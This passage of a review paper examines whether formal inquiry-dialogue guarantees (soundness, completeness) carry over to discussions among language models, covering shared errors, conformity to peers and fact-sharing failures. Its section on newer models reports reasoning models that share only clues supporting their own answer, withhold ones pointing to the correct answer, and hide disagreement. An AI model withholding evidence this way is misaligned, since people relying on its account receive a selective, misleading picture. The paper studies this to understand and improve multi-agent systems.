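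The largest study of shared errors is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

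| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

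The random rate is a low baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who had never met might converge on them too. This matters for explaining the agreement, but much less for predicting whether an inquiry would catch the error, because two models that accept the same wrong answer will not correct each other, whatever led them to it.

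Choosing models from different companies can reduce shared errors, but it does not guarantee that the models err independently. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models, which they used as judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

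Under a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The three frontier models, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

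Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of small models making rough numerical estimates. A few questions with extreme answers inflate that figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

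Mixing strong and weak models may help more than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of three frontier models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models made many more mistakes. An inquiry might make better use of the small models, since it doesn't count votes. A weak participant with one good objection can overturn a conclusion that all the others accept. But the same participant may also put false beliefs on the record, and the others would need to hold something that defeats them.

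### Beliefs that change during the dialogue

The proofs also assume that the agents' beliefs stay the same throughout the dialogue. In Black and Hunter's system, a new argument can change an agent's conclusions but not its belief base. The second step of the soundness proof relies on this. Suppose the patient's agent asserts that the pain is non-cyclical and later stops believing it. Because agents cannot retract anything, the belief stays on the record even though neither agent now holds it, and the argument for the mammogram still uses it. Whether the outcome is sound may then depend on whether it is compared with the agents' beliefs at the start or at the end.

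It isn't clear that a language model has a fixed set of beliefs even before the dialogue begins. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models in several wordings. They used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators confirmed that 92–98% of a sample kept exactly the same meaning. The models ran without random sampling, so any variation came from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings received conflicting answers, depending on the model and the test.

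Those models were mostly small or, like GPT-4.1, no longer recent, and newer ones may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of rewordings. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and a yes-or-no moral verdict leaves less room for variation than an open-ended answer to a factual question.

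In a dialogue, a model also sees what the others have said. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked how this changes its answers. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three, some with copies of one model and some mixed. The groups answered 100 questions from each of three tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, with five repetitions. Each model first answered alone and gave its reasons. In each of two further rounds, it saw the other models' responses and answered again. The group's final answer was the majority's.

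Across these rounds, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on the common-sense test and had mixed effects on the other two tests. The fewer of the other two models agreed with a right answer, the more likely a model was to abandon it. Right answers that had survived the first round of discussion were more likely to be abandoned in the second.

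The researchers also told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

This evidence has some weaknesses. When most initial answers are right, harmful changes can outnumber helpful ones even if a model is just as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. The instructions also asked for an updated answer that used the other models' reasoning as advice, which may have encouraged changes. And a model that changes its answer after reading an argument might be doing what an inquiry requires. Wynn and colleagues cannot fully separate the influence of the arguments from that of being outnumbered.

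Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, come closer to separating them, because their simulated peers could state an answer without giving a reason. They tested 23 open-weight models on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a general knowledge test, 55% on a difficult science test and 71% on a factual recall test. In most cases, they switched to the peers' answer. Adding a one-line reason to the peers' answers made little difference.

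Some of the original answers were lucky guesses. When the researchers counted only answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer, the rate fell to 15% for general knowledge and 34% for science. Rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 84% on general knowledge, and a model's size did not predict whether it would give way.

Some of this could be sensible caution, since four peers who disagree with you are some evidence that you are wrong. It is harder to defend being swayed by a group label that is no evidence of who is right. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers, and the models adopted it 13% of the time. The rate rose to 16% when the model and its peers were all assigned to "Group Blue", with no explanation of what the group was. It fell to 4% when the peers were assigned to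 "Group Green" instead.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the basic rate, to 7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels. But making a model harder to persuade has a drawback in an inquiry, where participants are supposed to use what the others know. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often models that had answered a question wrong accepted the right answer from their peers. Instructions that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less likely to learn from right ones. The most effective instruction from earlier research raised resistance by 8 percentage points on general knowledge and lowered acceptance of right answers by 15. Step-by-step reasoning improved both, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves.

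### Treating the record as the belief base

A designer might reply that nobody needs to know what a model really believes, because one could define its belief base as the set of its recorded assertions. That record is finite, public and stable.

A program can rebuild the tree of arguments from the record of the dialogue and confirm that the conclusion follows from it, whoever the participants are and whatever they privately believe. Black and Hunter describe a result of this kind by Prakken, who showed that in his persuasion dialogues the outcome computed from the moves matches the structure of arguments those moves build. His result does not compare the outcome with anyone's beliefs.

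The definition also reduces the effect of peer pressure. Black and Hunter's protocol forbids repeating an argument, so each argument counts once, no matter how many participants would endorse it. A majority can affect the verdict only by changing what the other participants contribute to the dialogue.

If a model gives in and abandons a right answer, the record will contain both its answers. Suppose it asserts *a* at level 2 and later asserts *not-a* at the same level. Each is then a blocking defeater of the other, and only a more trusted argument can break the tie. If there is none, neither claim is warranted, so the group loses the right answer but does not automatically adopt the wrong one.

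However, the new definition makes soundness much easier to achieve. In the dialogue with the withheld pregnancy, the union benchmark would now consist of the three beliefs on the record. The mammogram follows from those three, so the dialogue would count as sound. An omission could never make a dialogue unsound, because the benchmark would exclude whatever the participants left out.

The definition also doesn't require the record to match what the model would say in other circumstances, such as when someone asks it alone or in different words. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, show how much the two can differ. They asked four open-weight models to complete statements that require an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. Simulated peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. When a model adopted the peers'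 answer, the researchers examined its internal activity for signs of the original intermediate step, in this case Spain.

Ni and Zou found evidence of the premise in three of the four models. Spain, or its equivalent, was more often among the 100 words the model was most disposed to produce than an unrelated country or other control was. The difference was 85, 22 and 24 percentage points in those three models, but only 3 points in the fourth. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Even so, a record in which every model outputs "Rome" would overstate how far the models agree.

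In the same experiment, one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave way on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. This suggests that a visible record can help keep a model consistent, though presumably it would do so even when the earlier answer was false.

Having each model list its information about the question before it receives anyone else's contribution could restore part of the lost link. These private lists would serve as the belief bases, so the benchmark would again be independent of the discussion. Someone comparing the lists with the transcript could notice that a model had listed the pregnancy and never mentioned it. But a model might fail to list something it would have said in answer to a more specific question, and Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that its list would depend partly on the wording of the request.

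## Completeness: whether everything relevant gets said

A dialogue is complete if it reaches every conclusion that the union benchmark supports on the question. This requires agents to be thorough as well as truthful, because nobody can draw a conclusion from a belief that its holder never mentions. Black and Hunter's completeness proofs rely on thoroughness at a few identifiable steps.

### How the agents find every argument

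An argument inquiry is complete if its outcome contains every argument for the items on its query store that the union of the belief bases supports. The proof starts from the two consecutive closes that end the dialogue. Under the exhaustive strategy, an agent closes only when it has no assertion or opening left, and a close adds nothing to the record, so neither agent has anything left to contribute at the end. This is where the proof uses thoroughness, and the rest follows from it:

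1. Suppose an agent holds a fact that is on the query store. Until someone asserts the fact, this agent has a legal assertion available and cannot close. Since the dialogue did end, the fact must be on the record.
2. Suppose an agent holds a rule that leads to an item on the query store. By the same reasoning, someone must have opened an argument inquiry on that rule, which put the rule's conditions on a query store too.
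3. Now take any argument for a listed item that the union supports. If it is a single fact, step 1 puts it on the record. If it ends with a rule, step 2 lists the rule's conditions, and each condition has a smaller argument of its own. Repeating the reasoning on these smaller arguments eventually leads to facts. Once all the other pieces are public, the agent that holds the rule can construct the whole argument and must assert it.

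Together, completeness and soundness mean that the outcome contains exactly the arguments for listed items that a single reasoner with both belief bases could construct.

In one of Black and Hunter's examples, one agent holds the rules *a → b*, *b → c* and *c → d*, and the other holds the facts *a* and *b*. The agents are looking for arguments for *d*. By move 5 they have *b* on the record and an argument for *c*, so the first agent needs only its rule *c → d* to reach *d*. But the strategy also makes it open an inquiry on *a → b*, even though *b* is already on the record. The dialogue takes 17 moves and finds two arguments for *d*, one starting from *b* and the other from *a*.

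The longer argument could matter later, even though it may look superfluous. Suppose the fact *b* had level 3 and everything else had level 1. An objection to *b* at level 2 would then defeat the short argument but not the long one, which derives *b* from more trusted beliefs.

Thoroughness does not help if the protocol prevents agents from building arguments together. Black and Hunter point out that McBurney and Parsons's 2001 inquiry protocol lets agents exchange arguments but not build them together. Under that protocol, the two agents in the mammogram case would have had nothing to exchange.

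### The same tree as a single reasoner

The remaining step for warrant inquiry is to show that the agents' tree contains everything in a single reasoner's tree for the same root. Black and Hunter prove this by following an arbitrary path down the single reasoner's tree.

The path begins with the root argument, which is on the record. The next argument defeats the root. If an agent can construct this defeater alone, asserting it would add a node to the tree, so the assertion is legal and the agent cannot close until the defeater is in the tree.

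If neither agent can construct the defeater alone, one of them still holds its final rule. That rule's conclusion contradicts something in the root argument, and therefore something derivable from the record. This meets the condition for opening an argument inquiry on the rule, so the agent must open one before it closes. The inquiry will find the defeater because argument inquiries are complete. The same reasoning applies to each later argument on the path.

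An agent that closes early breaks this chain, as the patient's agent did by not disclosing the pregnancy. But agents do not always need the whole tree, because some branches cannot affect the verdict. For example, once one objection to the root is certain to stand, further objections make no difference. Black and Hunter mention another strategy, from Black's thesis, that produces only a pruned tree and is still sound and complete.

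### Only the first argument counts

The completeness result for warrant inquiry covers only the root argument, the first that either agent asserts for the claim. If the root argument is defeated, the outcome is empty, even if the agents' combined beliefs contain another, undefeated argument for the same claim.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two agents want to know whether a patient is allergic to penicillin:

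| Agent | Belief | Preference level |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's | The patient had a rash after taking penicillin | 2 |
| Clinic's | Rash → allergy | 2 |
| Hospital's | The patient did not have such a rash | 1 |
| Hospital's | A skin test was positive | 1 |
| Hospital's | Positive skin test → allergy | 2 |

The hospital's agent opens a warrant inquiry on the allergy (move 1). The clinic's agent asserts its argument from the rash, and this argument becomes the root (move 2). The hospital's agent replies that there was no such rash (move 3). This reply has level 1 and attacks a level 2 fact, so it is a proper defeater.

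The hospital's agent also has an argument for the allergy from the skin test, but it may not assert it. A second argument for the allergy would not change the tree, because it would neither attack the root nor counter the objection to the root. The agent may not open an argument inquiry on its skin test rule either, because nothing on the record implies that the patient is not allergic. Both agents have run out of moves, so they close the dialogue (moves 4 and 5) with an empty outcome.

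A single reasoner with all five beliefs would find no objection to the argument from the skin test and conclude that the patient is allergic. The dialogue still counts as complete, because the argument at its root really is defeated.

If the clinic's agent had opened the dialogue instead, the hospital's agent would have spoken next and asserted the argument from the skin test. That argument would have become the root, and the dialogue would have established the allergy in four moves. The verdict therefore depends on which agent opens the dialogue. When one agent holds both arguments, the verdict depends on the arbitrary numbering that breaks ties.

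The problem arises here because the objection is to a premise of the first argument. If the hospital's agent had objected to the allergy itself, a stronger argument from the skin test would have defeated the objection, so the agent could have asserted that argument in reply and the root would have survived.

One repair would be to collect every argument for the claim through argument inquiries, then test each in its own warrant inquiry. The protocol would need a new rule that lets the agents specify which argument they are testing. Without this repair, an empty outcome from thorough agents shows only that they found no argument or that the first one failed.

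Fan and Toni avoid this limitation in the broader of their two kinds of inquiry, where a contribution need only relate to an earlier one. Thorough agents eventually disclose every rule, assumption and objection that bears on the claim, directly or through other contributions. The record then matches the relevant part of their pooled beliefs, so the claim is acceptable on the record exactly when it is acceptable given all their beliefs.

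Their other kind of dialogue, which they call focused, examines only one way of proving or defending the claim, so it requires less disclosure. If thorough agents succeed in defending the claim this way, the claim is also acceptable given their pooled beliefs, under two of the three standards of acceptability that Fan and Toni consider. If the agents fail, the claim may still be acceptable. In Fan and Toni's example, the agents' combined beliefs contain the rules *a → p* and *b → p* and the fact *b*. The agents try *a*, find no support for it and end the dialogue after four utterances, although *p* follows from *b*.

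Fan and Toni also show that if one agent discloses everything that supports the claim, the dialogue will contain every argument for the claim that the agent could construct alone, whatever the other agent does. But arguments whose parts are divided between the agents require both to cooperate.

### Closing a question too early

A protocol can also lose relevant information by dropping questions as soon as an answer is found. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka, 2015) studies this problem in inquiries among any number of agents. The agents assert individual rules and facts, not whole arguments. A claim can be true, false, unknown or inconsistent, where inconsistent means the record supports both the claim and its negation.

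The agents share a public record and a list of open questions. An agent may assert a rule or fact only if it bears on a listed question, and the conditions of an asserted rule become new questions. The narrow-minded strategy removes a question from the list once the record contains any evidence about it, while the open-minded strategy keeps every question on the list.

Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka show with an example that the narrow-minded strategy is neither sound nor complete. Three agents want to know whether a team should enter a building. Agent 1 holds three rules and a fact:

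- The team should enter if the suspect is inside and has a hostage.
- The suspect is presumably inside unless surveillance has ruled it out.
- The suspect is inside if the suspect is armed and there were shots at the building.
- The suspect has a hostage.

Agent 2 knows that surveillance has ruled out the suspect's presence, and that the suspect is armed. Agent 3 has heard shots at the building. The dialogue could go like this:

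| Step | Assertion | Questions left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: enter if the suspect is inside and has a hostage | Enter? Inside? Hostage? |
| 2 | Agent 1: presume the suspect is inside unless surveillance has ruled it out | Enter? Hostage? Surveillance? |
| 3 | Agent 2: surveillance has ruled it out | Enter? Hostage? |
| 4 | Agent 1: the suspect has a hostage | Enter? |

At step 2, there is no surveillance report on the record, so the presumption applies. The record then supports the claim that the suspect is inside, and the question of whether the suspect is inside leaves the list. The report at step 3 removes the presumption. Nothing on the record now shows that the suspect is inside, but the question does not return to the list. Agent 1 therefore cannot assert its rule about weapons and shots, and the other agents never get to contribute what they know about either.

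The dialogue ends with the answer "unknown". A single reasoner with all seven entries would conclude that the team should enter, because in this example the surveillance report cancels the presumption without overriding the evidence from the weapon and the shots. If agent 1 had asserted the rule about weapons and shots at step 2, the dialogue would have reached that conclusion too.

Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka prove that the open-minded strategy is sound and complete. The completeness argument is that any missing rule or fact that would change the answer bears on a question still on the list, so the agent holding it would have asserted it before the dialogue ended. The proof again relies on thoroughness, since it assumes that agents withhold nothing. It also assumes that their belief bases do not change during the dialogue.

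The guarantee takes fairly few messages. Let *n* be the number of agents and *M* the size of the proof, meaning the number of rules and facts in the pooled beliefs that bear on the question. Agents may not repeat assertions, so there are at most *M* of them. After each assertion, up to *n* − 1 agents may ask for the current list of questions, and there may be two messages about agents joining or leaving. The total is at most *M* + (*n* − 1)*M* + 2*M* = (*n* + 2)*M* messages, which is of order *n* × *M*. In the example, with three agents and seven rules and facts, the limit is 35.

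Asserting rules and facts separately also reduces the number of assertions. For the ten-step chain of 41 beliefs, Black and Hunter's agents could need 1,024 assertions, while two open-minded agents would need at most 164 messages.

The narrow-minded strategy does not save computation in the worst case. To know which questions to drop, the system must recompute what the record supports after every assertion. Under the open-minded strategy, it does this only once, at the end.

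### Testing thoroughness in language models

A language model has no list of legal moves to exhaust, so we have to test whether it is thorough. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since the 1980s, using hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are split among the participants.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, created 65 such tasks for language models, called HiddenBench. In one task, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

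- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. As in the mammogram case, no participant can construct either objection alone.

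Li and colleagues compared a single model that received all the facts with groups of models that had to discuss them. The single model is an experimental version of the union benchmark, although unlike an ideal reasoner it makes mistakes. Across 15 models, the groups reached 30.1% accuracy and the fully informed models reached 80.7%. The best group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 67.1%, 31 percentage points below the same model with all the facts.

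To find out whether the models were failing to share facts or failing to use them, the researchers tried several changes on 18 of the tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra model summarises the disclosed facts each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure of all facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

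The results for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups reached 55% on the full benchmark, so the 18 tasks may exaggerate the improvements. But the forced disclosure results leave little doubt that the models could use the facts once they had them.

With forced disclosure, the system adds everything a model knows to its first message, so the model has no choice about what to reveal. This resembles Black and Hunter's fixed strategy, but it gives up privacy, which was one of their reasons for having a dialogue. Asking the models to share everything was much less effective. On three tasks, asking raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47%, compared with 73% for the fully informed model.

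The structured exchange is a compromise that does not require the models to disclose everything. In each of two rounds, every model shares one or two facts it considers relevant and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody tells the models that they have different information.

Some features of the tests make thoroughness harder than necessary. In the standard prompt, Li and colleagues told models to keep each contribution to one or two sentences, and did not mention that others might not have the same facts. They also used GPT-4.1 to generate most of the tasks and kept only those that it usually got right with all the facts and wrong without them. People find such tasks hard too. People working in groups of four on three of the tasks went from 12.5% accuracy before discussion to 38.5%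 afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

### Newer models and selective sharing

The models in that study are now more than a year old, but newer models that reason better are not necessarily more thorough. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including recent reasoning models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, on hidden-profile tasks. In each message, a model could recommend an answer and share at most one private clue.

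The reasoning models tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. The much older GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but was worse at using it. Its groups still gained more from discussion overall. A reasoning model that shares only supporting clues may be truthful, but it behaves like a participant in a persuasion dialogue.

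Mansuri and colleagues also modelled what happens when models hide their disagreement. In the model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. Having done so, it comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. An agent that states its own view may reconsider when it sees others disagree, and *γ* is the net rate at which this leads to the right answer. If only a few agents start out right, their share of the group is multiplied each round by

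1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The share grows only if *c* is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, for example, this threshold is about 0.55, so a correct minority can win the group over only if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

On HiddenBench and two of the three other benchmarks, groups further above their threshold gained less from discussion, as the model predicts. But groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicts. These recoveries happened when hidden clues reached the shared evidence, which the model cannot represent because it tracks only the agents' answers. An inquiry therefore needs agents to admit that they disagree and also to disclose the facts behind the disagreement.

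### How small omissions add up

A participant that discloses almost everything may still leave out a fact that the conclusion depends on. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 facts, and each has an independent 95% chance of coming up in the discussion. The probability that all of them come up is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that probability to 95% would require each fact to have about a 99.7% chance.

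The calculation assumes that the group needs every fact. If it could reach the right conclusion with any one of the 20 missing, its chance of having enough facts would be about 74%. If two participants hold each fact and each independently has a 95% chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 20 come up is about 95%. Independence is doubtful for copies of the same model, since they may overlook the same facts.

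An experiment in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) shows how much redundancy can help. The task was to identify one of 12 possible answers from 16 clue cards, each of which ruled out some answers or set another constraint. Small language models transcribed the cards they received. A program then checked the transcriptions against the cards and combined them into a public table, which a final model used to answer.

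| Distribution of cards | Decisive clues in the table | Table determines a unique answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% of trials | 26% |
| 3 models, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% of trials | 96% |
| 4 models, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% of trials | 100% |

With about a quarter of the decisive clues missing, the table still almost always determined the answer, because the clues overlapped. By contrast, the instructions for generating HiddenBench tasks require that removing any one private fact leave the answer undetermined.

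Where missing facts do matter, a partial record can be worse than none. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) had models discuss HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds, then had a fresh copy of the model make the decision. The fresh copy did worse with the full transcript than with no notes, because the models had not brought out the useful evidence during the discussion.

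The researchers then used scripted discussions to control which facts were on the record. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 6% of the time with only the shared facts, about 70% with all the facts, and 91% with only the private ones. It did better with the private facts alone because the shared facts in these tasks favour a wrong answer, and the model gave them too much weight. Part of the problem was that the record listed who held each fact. In a separate set of tasks, removing these labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared.

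Selecting facts for relevance did not solve the problem. In this arrangement, when the record had room for only some of the facts, even a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points lower than a rule that kept the facts mentioned by the fewest participants. The misleading facts were true and relevant, so the filter kept them and sometimes left out the facts that outweighed them. Black and Hunter's protocol also uses relevance to decide what agents may leave unsaid, but this is safe only because their agents still say everything relevant.

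## Putting language-model talk into a form that can be checked

The proofs about termination, soundness and completeness concern agents that exchange formulas, so anyone who reads the record can check mechanically whether premises yield a claim and whether two arguments conflict. Language models exchange prose, so the proofs cannot apply to them until someone translates the prose into formulas. If another language model does the translating, its mistakes enter the dialogue before the proofs apply.

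### Six steps from a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the agents in the mammogram dialogue were language models, and one of them wrote: "She's pregnant, though, so I'd hold off on X-rays." Getting from this sentence to a verdict takes six steps:

| Step | With formal moves | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the move | The move carries a label | A model chooses a label |
| Extract premises and claim | The argument lists them | A model picks them out |
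| Fill in what was left unsaid | Nothing is left unsaid | A model guesses, or asks the speaker |
| Detect conflicts | A program looks for a claim and its negation | A model judges whether two statements clash |
| Update commitments | A program adds the premises to the record | A program adds them if a model judges them to be new |
| Compute the verdict | A program marks the tree of arguments | A program marks the tree of arguments |

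A program can evaluate formal moves entirely by rules. In Black and Hunter's system, it can find conflicts by comparing symbols and determine whether an attack succeeds by comparing two preference levels. It doesn't have to decide which part of an argument an attack hits, because an argument contains no superfluous beliefs and so can contain only one smaller argument for any given claim.

When the input is prose, a model may carry out each of the first five steps. For the sentence above, it has to recognise an assertion, separate the premise (she is pregnant) from the claim (no X-rays), supply the unstated rule that connects them, and identify the claim as a reason against a mammogram. The guarantee covers only the steps after the last one a model carries out, so the verdict is sure to be right only if the translated arguments and attacks are right.

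A designer can move that point earlier by having a model translate every message into a fixed vocabulary of symbols. A program can then detect the conflicts. But the model may translate "hold off on X-rays" as *no mammogram* or as some other symbol, and whether the program finds a conflict depends on which symbol it uses.

### Classifying moves and declaring a loser

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* measures how well models perform the first step. Its debating platform, PERSUASIO, gives every sentence one of six labels: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a neutral question, conceding or retracting. The researchers had GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium label 60 sentences, ten of each type. The models chose the right label about two thirds of the time. Their average F1 scores across the six types were 0.60 to 0.62. F1 reflects both missed cases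 and false alarms, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

Many of the errors came from confusing asking why with asking a neutral question. When the researchers left out the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

A question's label determines which replies are legal, so a program that receives the wrong label will enforce the wrong list of replies. For example, a participant may deny the statement in reply to a neutral question, but may only give reasons or retract in reply to "why?"

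PERSUASIO also relies on a model to update commitments. The rule is that a claim joins the speaker's commitments unless it is already among them, and a model judges whether an earlier sentence meant the same thing. (A ban on repetition needs the same judgement.)

Even the verdict depends on a model's judgment. A participant loses if it concedes the opponent's opening claim or retracts its own, but a model must decide whether a sentence does either. Each language model in a debate judges for itself whether it has lost. The instructions also rank conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

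This makes the study's main result hard to interpret. Thirteen students and nine systems built from the three models held 192 debates about British politics. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts found all nine systems more persuasive than any of the students. But in the ranking based on who won the debates, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The researchers conclude that the models' fluency exceeds their logical strength. That may be true, but they acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others. A system that never conceded could therefore rank above one that argued better but conceded readily.

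### One missed conflict reverses the verdict

Suppose the surgeon's agent in the mammogram dialogue states its rule about pregnancy as "pregnant patients should avoid X-rays", and the translator writes the rule's conclusion as *avoid X-rays* instead of *no mammogram*. A doctor would see that the rule counts against a mammogram, but a program that compares symbols would not detect the conflict, because *avoid X-rays* is not the negation of *mammogram*.

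If the agents still put all five beliefs on record, the tree would contain only the argument for the mammogram. Nothing would defeat that argument, so the outcome would be that the patient should have the mammogram. Both agents would have been truthful and thorough, and the program would have computed the verdict correctly from its input.

Under Black and Hunter's protocol, the surgeon's agent may not open its inquiry on the pregnancy rule at move 11, because the conclusion *avoid X-rays* contradicts nothing on the record. It has to close instead, so the dialogue ends after 11 moves without any agent mentioning the pregnancy. Because relevance under the protocol depends on conflicts, missing a conflict can also keep a decisive fact off the record.

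To repair the translation, someone would have to add a rule from *avoid X-rays* to *no mammogram*. The more obvious rule, that a mammogram involves X-rays, would not be enough, because Black and Hunter's agents apply rules only from conditions to conclusions and could not reason backward from *avoid X-rays*.

If a model labels two statements as conflicting when they are compatible, the error can do as much damage as missing a real conflict. A harmless remark may then defeat a good argument, or it may defeat a genuine objection and so let a bad argument stand.

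Both kinds of error have many opportunities to occur, because the number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the number of statements. Twenty statements form 190 pairs, so a model that judged each pair correctly 99% of the time would still make about two mistakes on average. Most mistakes might not affect the verdict, but the mammogram example shows that a single one can change it.

### Arguments with missing steps

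People rarely state rules like the one from *avoid X-rays* to *no mammogram*, because they expect their listeners to supply them. An argument with unstated parts is called an enthymeme. For example, a man might tell his wife she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain, without adding that people need umbrellas when it rains.

Black and Hunter (2008), in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, describe how two agents can exchange arguments with unstated premises. Each agent keeps its own estimate of what the two can treat as common knowledge. The speaker may leave out premises that it considers common knowledge, and the listener searches its own estimate for premises that would complete the argument. If it finds none, it queries the argument, and the speaker repeats it with one more premise. This can continue until the speaker has stated the whole argument, so the listener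 always ends up with some complete version.

Black and Hunter prove that these dialogues terminate and are sound and complete, so if the agents' combined beliefs contain an argument for the claim, the agents will eventually agree on one. But they may agree on the same words while having different arguments in mind. In one example, the speaker's argument relies on a rule that *b* and *c* together lead to *a*, but the speaker states only *b* and *c*. The listener thinks it is common knowledge that *b* alone leads to *a*, so it completes the argument with that rule. It doesn't notice the mistake because it queries an argument only when it can find no way to complete it.

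Such a difference can affect the verdict once the agents weigh objections. Someone who objects to a mammogram by saying "But she's pregnant" might mean that pregnant patients should avoid X-rays, or that the pregnancy explains the pain, so there is nothing to look for. Evidence that the pain began before the pregnancy would defeat only the second argument.

The unstated part can also be the conclusion. *Towards a sound and complete dialogue system for handling enthymemes*, by Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, describes two agents debating whether to publish information about Bob's affair. One argues against publication, partly on the grounds that Bob is no longer a public figure. The other replies that Bob is the UN envoy for the Middle East. Most listeners would take this as an objection. But the reply does not negate anything in the first agent's argument, so a program finds no attack and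 the argument against publication stands.

Their system lets the first agent ask "So what?" The second agent then has to add that a UN envoy is a public figure, which makes the conflict explicit. Xydis and colleagues proved that leaving things unsaid in this way does not change the verdict if the participants are honest, make every available move, and correctly understand each other's intended arguments.

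### When participants misunderstand each other

A later system, presented in *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022), drops the assumption that participants always understand each other. The paper gives the example of a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice has found a job and wants to eat at a restaurant. Bob says she can't afford it because she owes money. Alice replies that she has made a deal with her creditors, and when Bob asks what she means, she explains that she doesn't have to pay her bills today.

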